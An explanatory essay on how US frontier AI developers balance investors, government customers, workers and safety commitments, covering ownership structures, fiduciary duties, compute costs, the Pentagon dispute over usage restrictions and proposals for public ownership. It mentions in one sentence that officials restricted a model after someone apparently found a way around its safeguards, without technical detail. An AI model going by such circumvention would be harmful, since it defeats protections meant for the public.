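# How AI companies balance investors, government customers, workers and safety commitments

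## The companies, their owners and what each group wants

A few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States, the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Each has investors who expect a return, sells to governments or wants to, employs specialists its rivals want to hire, and has published promises about safety. A company can often satisfy all of these groups, but when their interests conflict, someone has to decide which to put first.

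All six companies are privately owned: they belong to founders, staff, investors or a foundation rather than a state. Some governments' investment funds hold minority stakes, as Singapore's does in Anthropic. Financial journalists often use "private" more narrowly, for a company whose shares do not trade on an exchange, and in that sense only OpenAI is still private. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) put the company's value that morning at $1.5 trillion.

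### Who owns them and who controls them

Owning part of a company and controlling it are separate matters, because a company can issue shares with many votes, one vote or none.

| Developer | Legal form, late 2026 | Main owners | Who controls the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation, listed | Founders, staff, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, other investors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors; the founders hold 50.1% of general votes |
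| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation, unlisted | Microsoft (about 27%) and the OpenAI Foundation (about 26%) in October 2025, before later share sales; staff and other investors | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, with about half of Alphabet's votes |
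| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes |
| Microsoft | Ordinary listed corporation | Public shareholders, above all index funds | No single holder; one vote per share |
| SpaceX with xAI | Ordinary listed corporation | Elon Musk, other investors, public shareholders | Musk, with a majority of votes |

Anthropic set out its arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's arrangement dates from its reorganisation in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) put the OpenAI Foundation's shares at about $130 billion. OpenAI reported at the time that Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion.

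Outside shareholders could outvote management at Microsoft, but not at Meta or SpaceX, even if they all agreed. At Anthropic and OpenAI, they do not choose most of the board. Investors in the last four companies still have influence, mainly because they can sell their shares or refuse to invest more.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Company directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves before they decide, and they must put the company and its shareholders ahead of themselves. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors must ultimately serve the shareholders' interests. Delaware's Court of Chancery applied this principle in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders wanted to protect its community-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder.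 Chancellor William Chandler held that the directors of a for-profit company may not adopt a policy that openly aims at something other than the company's economic value to shareholders.

Judges give directors wide discretion. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake. A board that pays for safety tests needs only a plausible account of how the tests serve shareholders in the long run. An AI developer can nearly always give one, since an accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers.

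A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Delaware law requires its directors to balance that purpose with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but it does not rank the three. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

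Delaware law also gives the directors of a PBC generous protection. They meet their duty to balance competing interests if they are informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. Only shareholders with holdings above a minimum size can sue over that balance, so members of the public cannot. In practice, PBC status allows a board to put safety ahead of profit but does much less to require it.

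A company can also give up PBC status. Since 2020, Delaware has let a PBC convert to an ordinary corporation by a simple majority shareholder vote, unless its charter requires a larger majority. xAI was founded in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent. Nevada's corporate records show that it had dropped the status by May 2024. At the time, its founder, Musk, was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission.

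It is unclear whether investors mind the PBC form. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that it could lead some of them to discount the stock. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, before falling back to around $95. The form clearly did not deter buyers, but these prices don't show what they would have paid for the same business as an ordinary corporation.

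### The four claims

Investors want their shares to be worth more than they paid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic plans no dividends, so its investors' return has to come from a rising share price, which depends on growth. Some investors also have other interests and can gain from a decision that costs Anthropic money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each put large sums into Anthropic, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes how they also rent it computers, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic has warned its shareholders that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from what it orders.

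Government customers, like others, want a fair price and reliable service, but they often also want control over how they use the product. AI developers normally attach usage restrictions, which forbid certain uses. A defence ministry may instead want a contract for "any lawful use", which would let it use the model for any legal purpose, whatever the developer's own policy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 began over such usage restrictions. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, as other large customers can, but it can also change the law or bar the supplier from public contracts.

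Workers want good pay, work that fits their conscience, and job security, and these aims can conflict. Much of their pay comes as shares, so they benefit from a high share price, as investors do. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the day the company listed, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Some people joined these companies because of their stated missions and object to working on weapons or releasing a model they think is unsafe, which can conflict with their interest in a high share price. Engineers also have reason to worry about job security, because they are building systems that write software, which is their own trade. Workers have bargaining power because few people can do the work and several rich companies want to hire them.

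Each developer has made safety commitments in a published framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. These commitments would mostly benefit members of the public, who have no contract with the company and no vote in it. They depend on directors, staff, regulators and courts to make the company keep its commitments.

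The activity that is supposed to earn Anthropic's investors their return, using AI to speed up the building of better AI, is also one that the company has promised to treat as a danger. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that this is the core plan and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at it. A week later Anthropic amended the prospectus to warn that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety framework for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. On 10 November it said that it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models weeks before the first filing, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially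 the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone and would want the whole industry to do so.

### What computing costs

These conflicts are sharper because frontier models are expensive. Training a model and running it for customers takes vast numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which the industry calls compute. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. According to Forlini, the company spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion of revenue.

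The sums promised for the future are far larger, and published totals differ. Anthropic's October prospectus listed the components but left the total blank. Forlini put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. On 2 November, Anthropic gave its own total of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The often-quoted $800 billion is therefore about $100 billion too low.

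| When Anthropic's commitments fall due | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Twelve months from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| From then to the end of 2030 | about $381 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Its commitments for the first year are slightly more than that, and they then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, so growth could close the gap quickly if it continued. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay its suppliers for years, even though its customers can leave when they like. Some of the agreements may require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it does not use.

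Amodei said in December 2025 that a developer has to order capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring. If it orders too little, its customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Ordering late is expensive too. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for its donation-matching programme.

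Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and the listing brought in more. The financial pressure comes from bills due in later years, which Anthropic can cover only with rapid growth or new investors.

OpenAI has less freedom to ignore investors. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of about $852 billion, mainly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). In September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, so it cut its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Those investors changed OpenAI's plans even though they had no power to replace its board. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft can fund much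 of their computing with profits from older businesses, but even Google announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for AI.

### A launch three months late

An invented case shows how these groups' demands can conflict. A developer earns $12 billion a quarter and has a new model ready for release on 1 March. It expects the model to add $2 billion of revenue in its first three months. Its safety framework commits it to testing whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the first results are ambiguous. The head of safety asks for three months to run trials with human volunteers and build better filters. A rival will launch a comparable model in April.

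If the board agrees, investors lose the $2 billion or receive it late, while the bills for compute stay the same. If customers worth 3% of revenue also move to the rival permanently, the company loses $360 million in revenue every quarter. In exchange, investors reduce the risk of a disaster that could force the company to withdraw the model. An investor who holds shares in both companies loses little when customers switch between them, and Axios expects most large institutions to spread their money across the industry.

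The defence ministry had wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in its own networks. Those weaknesses stay open until June, so the ministry may ask for early access. Health officials in the same government would prefer the tests. Inside the company, staff who had planned to sell shares in the spring may get a lower price, and some engineers will resent watching a competitor launch first. The safety researchers get the time they asked for, and a few who would have resigned over a March launch stay.

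The company keeps its promise even though doing so visibly hurts it, which gives outsiders some reason to believe its next one. How much safer the public is depends on the rival's model. If that model has the same dangerous abilities and no equivalent filters, anyone who wants help with a weapon can get it in April, and the delay will have protected people for only a few weeks.

Company law would seldom settle the question. The directors of an ordinary corporation could approve the delay as good for shareholders in the long run, and those of a public benefit corporation could approve it even if they expected shareholders to lose. Either board could also decide to launch on 1 March, and would probably meet its fiduciary duty if its members were informed and disinterested. The decision would depend on who the directors were and who had the power to replace them.

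## Who inside the company should have the last word: founders and trustees, shareholders or workers

The power to replace directors could belong to founders and mission trustees, to shareholders, or partly to workers. Each arrangement has serious defenders, who mostly agree that a developer should be careful with dangerous models but disagree about whom to trust to decide when being careful is expensive.

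### Founders and trustees

When a company delays a model, investors see the lost revenue within a quarter but never see the accident that the delay prevented. A board that investors can replace therefore has a reason to delay too little, even if its members care about safety. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School predicts that Anthropic's share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors will then push back.

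The proposed remedy is to give control to people whom investors cannot remove. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Dario Amodei promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure and would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on the same day he compared the company's pace to driving, saying it could go at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 while it worked out how to do 200 safely.

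The trust and the founders' majority of general votes back the promise, and together they shield the board from investors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

The main objection to shielding a company's leaders is that they can use the protection to do whatever they want, including rush. Zuckerberg and Musk also have majority votes, which don't oblige them to be cautious. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion, so they have a lot to gain from growth. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of the technology and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

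Defenders can answer that Anthropic added trustees for this reason. NPR reports that the founders can abolish the trust only if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. Tallarita worries that founders and staff could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. Under the unanimity rule, a single founder who sided with the trustees could prevent the others from abolishing the trust.

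### What the return figures show

If founders' control made companies careless with money, investors in those companies should earn poor returns. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) compiles returns for 9,253 American listings from 1980 to 2024. It compares companies that have one class of shares with dual-class companies, which have two or more, usually so that insiders keep more votes.

| Type of listing | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from similar companies |
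| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Ritter measures returns from the close of the first trading day and compares each company with others of similar size and valuation. His figures suggest that unequal voting rights don't usually ruin early investors, at least in technology. In other industries, unequal voting rights make little difference to returns.

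These figures don't show that founder control causes higher returns. Founders with an unusually promising business can demand more votes, so better companies may be more likely to become dual-class. The two technology groups also come from different periods. Nearly half of the dual-class companies went public in 2015 or later, compared with about 7% of the single-class ones, many of which date from the dot-com boom. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. The figures are also simple averages, which a few extremely successful companies can pull up.

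Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) studied American companies from 1980 to 2019 and found that dual-class companies start with higher valuations than single-class ones, but the advantage tends to fade as they age. They suggest the cause may be a growing gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits. An insider who controls a company but owns only a tenth of it bears only a tenth of the losses from a bad decision.

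Anthropic's founders are already in roughly that position. Going by Lichtenberg's share counts, the seven together own about 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% and the same majority of general votes. A shareholder advocate would see them as spending other investors' money. But someone who worries about founders rushing for profit should welcome the change, because the founders would have less to gain. We can't settle that argument with Ritter's returns, which don't measure safety.

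### Shareholders

The case for shareholder control rests on accountability. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call people who can override investors in the name of a mission "agents without principals". A company can measure profit and reward managers for it, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so it cannot write a contract that rewards these people for serving the mission well. If investors cannot dismiss them either, nobody can correct their mistakes.

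Critics usually predict that such guardians will do too little, giving way to investors, founders and staff who want growth. Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, accept that risk but add that guardians may also do too much, hurting investors and setting back their own cause. They found only three companies that combined outside investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

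To buy Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever agreed to an eleven-seat board on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran finance and operations, while the board was responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. By the board's account, its objections saved a Vermont factory from closure in 2008.

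In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. They objected to sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank, and Israeli law did not let Zinger refuse customers by location. Unilever, the parent company, opposed the decision. After the decision was announced, at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently transferring the rights to the Israeli business to Zinger, which made him its owner.

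Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the former directors have challenged the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter's evidence about the mission is stronger than their evidence about the financial losses. They link the affair to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value and to its chief executive's departure. But Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the chief executive had also led a failed bid for GSK's consumer health business. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

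*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues instead that Ben & Jerry's mission was vulnerable because nobody could check its parent company, Unilever. On this reading, the mission's guardians had too little power, since Unilever could give away what they were trying to protect. Fried and Reiter could reasonably point to OpenAI in reply. Its directors had full legal control in 2023 but still had to take back Sam Altman as chief executive after 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave, and more legal power would not have kept those employees.

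Fried and Reiter's preferred remedy is a "kill switch" that lets investors dismiss the guardians. In May 2026 they praised Anthropic for having one that a large enough majority of shareholders could use alone. Under the terms NPR described in November, every founder must also agree, so outside investors have lost the independent check that made Anthropic's design attractive to them. Fried had already cautioned that the design was untested, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*.

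Many large investors object to unequal voting rights, whatever the company's mission. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), whose members include large pension funds, wrote to SpaceX before its listing. It argued that votes should match economic stakes because a single class of shares keeps the board answerable to every owner. Open MIC's *Investor Brief* reports that under SpaceX's unequal voting structure, nobody can remove Musk as chief executive without his consent.

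Investors who accept unequal votes at first often ask for a sunset clause, which ends the arrangement after a set period. The Council's policy in *Voting on Voting Rights* (2025) is to ask newly listed companies for one. Neuberger Berman's *CIO Weekly Perspectives* recommends that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic move gradually towards one vote per share. ISS, which advises funds on how to vote, generally recommends opposing directors at companies with unequal votes but makes an exception for some sunset clauses, according to JD Supra's *ISS Releases Proposed Policy Updates for 2026 Annual Shareholder Meetings*. But big index-fund firms have retreated from the campaign for equal votes, according to Kerber's *A defense of dual-class shares, from root beer to SpaceX*.

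### When safety pays, and when it does not

Defenders of shareholder control can argue that a profit-seeking owner already wants safe models, since accidents bring lawsuits and drive customers away. This incentive works well when the customer suffers the harm, can trace it to the product and can switch to another supplier.

It works badly when the harm falls on outsiders. People who catch a disease that someone engineered with a model's help are not the company's customers, and they may never be able to prove that the model was involved. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus has little on the risks to everyone other than investors, and calls for a second document covering them.

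Very large harms are a further problem, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $5 billion on a delay that cuts the chance of a $20 trillion disaster from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. The delay prevents $20 billion of expected harm, four times its cost. But the shareholders can lose at most their $1 trillion, so that reduction is worth only $1 billion to them. They would do better to launch without the delay, even if courts worked perfectly and victims could prove everything.

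Shareholders may be more careful than this sum implies, because large funds own pieces of the whole economy and a disaster of that size would hurt their other holdings. Fried and Reiter also doubt that a large majority of shareholders would dismiss guardians when humanity was really in danger, partly because shareholders would fear public anger or government intervention. This is reassuring only if shareholders recognise the danger in time, and people inside the company are best placed to recognise it.

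### Workers

Staff who test a model learn about alarming results before directors, regulators or investors do. They are also hard to replace. Advocates of worker voice want to turn these advantages into formal rights, so that a worried engineer has options other than staying silent or quitting.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold developers to account while government oversight was weak. Ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, they wrote, because it mainly covers illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were still legal. They asked companies to:

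- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
- support open criticism
- refrain from punishing staff who go public after other channels fail.

The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI did not give their names.

Later protests were about more than the right to speak. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly to challenge the company's defence work. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Huamani reports. Coxon had to leave to be heard so widely, a problem the 2024 letter set out to fix.

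Seats on the board would give workers a stronger voice. Since 1976, Germany has required companies with more than 2,000 employees to let workers elect half of the supervisory board, although shareholders can choose the chair, who has a tie-breaking vote. Anthropic has created a class of shares for its staff, but these shares carry votes only on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, so staff votes could weaken the people appointed to guard the mission.

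The best objection is that staff are investors too. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of its equity, an average of $44 million each. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees with shares "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the social mission. The OpenAI staff who forced Altman's return also had money at stake, though they may have sincerely believed the board was wrong.

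Advocates could reply that companies choose how to pay staff and could reserve staff seats for people who hold no shares, though few specialists would give up shares at current prices. A better answer is that the right to warn does not depend on what most employees want, so one person with evidence of danger can use it even if thousands of colleagues are hoping for a higher share price. The objection therefore weakens proposals for staff votes much more than it weakens the demands in the 2024 letter, although protecting employees who speak up would still leave the decision with someone else.

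### The facts in dispute

The case for protecting founders from investors depends partly on how far a company's share price falls when it acts cautiously. If Anthropic postponed a major model for safety reasons and its shares barely moved, founders would have less reason to demand that protection. Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks, so there is almost no record of how investors respond.

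It is also unclear how guardians behave once nobody outside can dismiss them. Three companies are too few to tell, and one of them is an ice cream company, which may be a poor guide to how AI companies would fare. Fried told Gioino that if Anthropic's arrangement worked for 10 or 15 years, others might copy it.

The case for giving shareholders the last word depends heavily on how large the likely harms are and who would suffer them. Owners who want profit will pay to prevent modest failures that hit paying customers, but they won't pay enough to prevent failures that could kill large numbers of outsiders.

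The case for giving workers the last word depends on whether people with millions of dollars in shares will still report a danger that could lower the shares' value. Coxon did so while resigning. Nobody outside these companies knows how many others have seen similar dangers and kept quiet.

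## Whether the state should be a customer, a regulator or an owner

A government can buy from an AI developer, regulate it or own part of it. In 2026 the Pentagon fought with Anthropic over the terms of a purchase, officials temporarily restricted one of the company's models, and politicians as far apart as President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to hold shares in AI companies. The use of AI to analyse personal data that agencies buy without a warrant shows why the choice between these roles matters.

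### Records the government can buy

Commercial brokers collect and sell location and browsing data from phones and apps. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (ACLU and CDT, 2026), a court filing by two American civil-liberties groups, describes how government agencies buy this data. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from smartphones in the United States for two and a half years. Its staff need only internal approval to search the data. Other parts of the Pentagon have bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

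In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that investigators need a warrant to get this kind of location history from a phone company. Agencies have kept buying similar data from brokers, and the FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still did so, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). No federal statute forbids the purchases. The House passed a ban in 2024, but the Senate did not.

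Suppose a defence agency has bought the movements of every phone in an American city, without names attached, and asks a developer's model to identify each phone's owner and profile that person's habits, friends and reading. The agency's lawyers conclude that this is legal. The Pentagon says it does not carry out mass surveillance of Americans, but the ACLU and CDT point out that AI can process in moments what would once have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months.

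### The customer decides

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, would have the developer do the profiling. In his view, Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations under them, and suppliers comply. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quotes him objecting to any company adding policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". On this view, a developer that dislikes the work can ask Congress to change the law, as anyone else can, but it has no mandate to impose its own rule in the meantime.

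Michael also has a practical argument. SecurityWeek reports that he spent three months negotiating with Anthropic over possible uses. He described a Chinese hypersonic missile and then a swarm of drones, and the company offered an exception for each. He decided that negotiating individual exceptions could not work because he could not predict everything the military might need over the next 20 years. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work. According to Fortune (2026), Michael recalled fearing a refusal or an outage in the middle of a fight, with no other supplier to turn to.

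Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has a lot of sympathy for this position and thinks the military should make military decisions. But in *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk* (Wittes and Rozenshtein, 2026), he points out that suppliers attach conditions to their products all the time. A company may insist on its conditions, in which case the government may decline to buy. Michael's fear of depending on one supplier is a good reason to hire several, as the Pentagon had begun to do in 2025 with contracts for four developers, but a weaker reason to make each of them accept any lawful use.

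The appeal to Congress is also weaker than it sounds. Congress never voted to let agencies buy these records, and the demand for "any lawful use" came from a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. Some of the limits on military AI are the department's own guidelines, which it can rewrite. On surveillance, Michael's defenders can answer that senators voted in 2024 on an amendment to stop the purchases, according to the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), and that choosing not to ban something is also a democratic decision.

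### The supplier may refuse

Anthropic would refuse to help the government profile people on a mass scale. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop two restrictions on how the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, could use the company's models. They bar mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. Each purchased record may be harmless alone, but a powerful model can combine millions of them into a picture of anyone's life.

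This answers the point about the Senate well. When legislators tolerated the purchases, agencies had too few analysts to make full use of the data. AI removes that limit, though legislators never voted to remove it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, concludes that until Congress acts, any company may reasonably insist on its own guardrails (EFF, 2026).

A week after his refusal, Amodei (2026) added in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concern broad areas of use. That partly answers Michael, since officers don't need to call a supplier about a ban they already know. They might still need to ask what it covers, because, as Rozenshtein notes, people can disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and someone has to settle the doubtful cases.

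Even Anthropic's allies dislike relying on the company. In another article, EFF complains that companies and the government are deciding people's privacy in contract negotiations, and says Congress and the courts should set limits on surveillance. A chief executive can change their mind or lose their job. Amodei's exception also protects only people in the United States, because he supports lawful foreign intelligence work.

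A refusal also doesn't necessarily stop the profiling. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider if it dropped Anthropic, and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI within days. It also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is fighting in court. The best defence of refusing is that it gains time and draws attention. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) cited the failed talks while urging Congress to close the gaps in the law, which Amodei agrees is Congress's job.

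### The law binds both sides

If Congress regulated frontier AI, neither Michael nor Amodei would set the terms alone. A statute could treat frontier AI as critical infrastructure, as governments treat power and telephone networks. Developers would have to keep essential customers supplied, protect their models from theft, and report dangerous capabilities and accidents. The law could also define what agencies may do with the models.

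Such a law could meet both men's concerns. A duty of service would reduce the risk that a supplier cuts off troops during an operation. A warrant requirement would protect the people in the city's phone data, and it would bind every developer, so the agency could not get around one developer's refusal by asking another.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that American developers will stay private but operate increasingly "like regulated strategic infrastructure". It expects the government to begin with reporting and testing, then require permission for some training runs and releases, and later bring developers into classified work with priority access to chips and power. It does not recommend a particular statute.

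Tech Policy Press argues for fixed, public rules in place of private ultimatums. The article's best evidence is the dispute over Fable 5, an Anthropic model that the government restricted in June 2026 because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. Officials, intelligence agencies and Amazon's cloud business appear to have improvised the decision. An executive order that month had created a voluntary way for companies to show models to the government before release, but there was no settled process for resolving disagreements.

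Getting the law passed is difficult. In March 2026 a coalition including Demand Progress opposed renewing Section 702, a power to collect foreigners' communications, unless Congress also closed the data-broker loophole. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Congress let Section 702 lapse in June. The lapse did not outlaw government purchases from data brokers, which don't rely on Section 702.

A law could also make matters worse. The government would write rules for a product it wants to use, and a broad duty of service might require a developer to help with surveillance. The Cairo Review article adds that unpredictable government control could push users towards open Chinese models. Supporters of a law can reply that people can read a statute, challenge it in court and campaign to repeal it, which is much harder with a confidential contract.

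If a statute required a warrant, the developer would refuse the profiling until the agency produced one. If the statute expressly allowed the work, the developer would do it and report it as required. But no such statute exists yet, so a company that believes in this approach still has to choose between Michael's answer and Amodei's.

### The public owns the developer

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own voting shares in large AI companies. His bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax on these companies, payable in their own shares. The tax would apply to companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission would vote them to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would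 nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

Sen. Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI learned from humanity's books, songs and research, so humanity should share the wealth and help decide how companies use AI. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, shared among about 340 million people. The source of the cash is less certain, because Anthropic plans no dividends and the fund would have to change that policy or sell shares.

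Owning half the shares would not automatically give the government control, because voting power at companies such as Anthropic is not proportional to share ownership. Sanders's article therefore also calls for the government to have equal representation on each company's board.

The idea has support well beyond the left. Sam Altman asked to meet Sanders about the proposal, and Hajdari (2026) reports that Altman, Sanders and President Trump all want the public to have a stake but disagree about its size. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has warned other technology executives that "we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026).

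In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the US take over the two companies, but only if they fail in the financial markets. Their research would be run as national laboratories under Congress, and their computing like a public water or electricity utility. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. Anthropic's record listing, three months after the proposal was published, made such a failure look much less likely.

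Keeping staff would be another obstacle. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave. Many of Anthropic's employees might leave, because so much of their wealth is in company shares. Lockwood, criticising a separate proposal for public AI, calls the idea of affordable, mission-driven AI staff absurd and says a public laboratory would still need private data centres and software designers.

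The deeper problem is whether anyone independent could refuse the defence agency's request for profiles. In a national laboratory, managers would answer to the same government as the agency, and there would be no outside supplier to refuse. Under the senator's bill, the developer could refer the request to the commission, but the president nominates its members. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that nationalised AI would reward companies for pleasing politicians, and cites OECD reports of political interference in state-owned firms. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) sees both Sanders's and Trump's ideas as routes to state control.

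Supporters of public ownership can argue that Congress would oversee a national laboratory more openly than any investor oversees a company today. The senator's bill also leaves half of each company to other owners and requires Senate confirmation. These safeguards are real, but they would be weakest when one party held both the presidency and the Senate. Public ownership is more convincing as a way to share the profits of AI than as a way to restrain a government that wants to misuse it.

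### Several people who can say no

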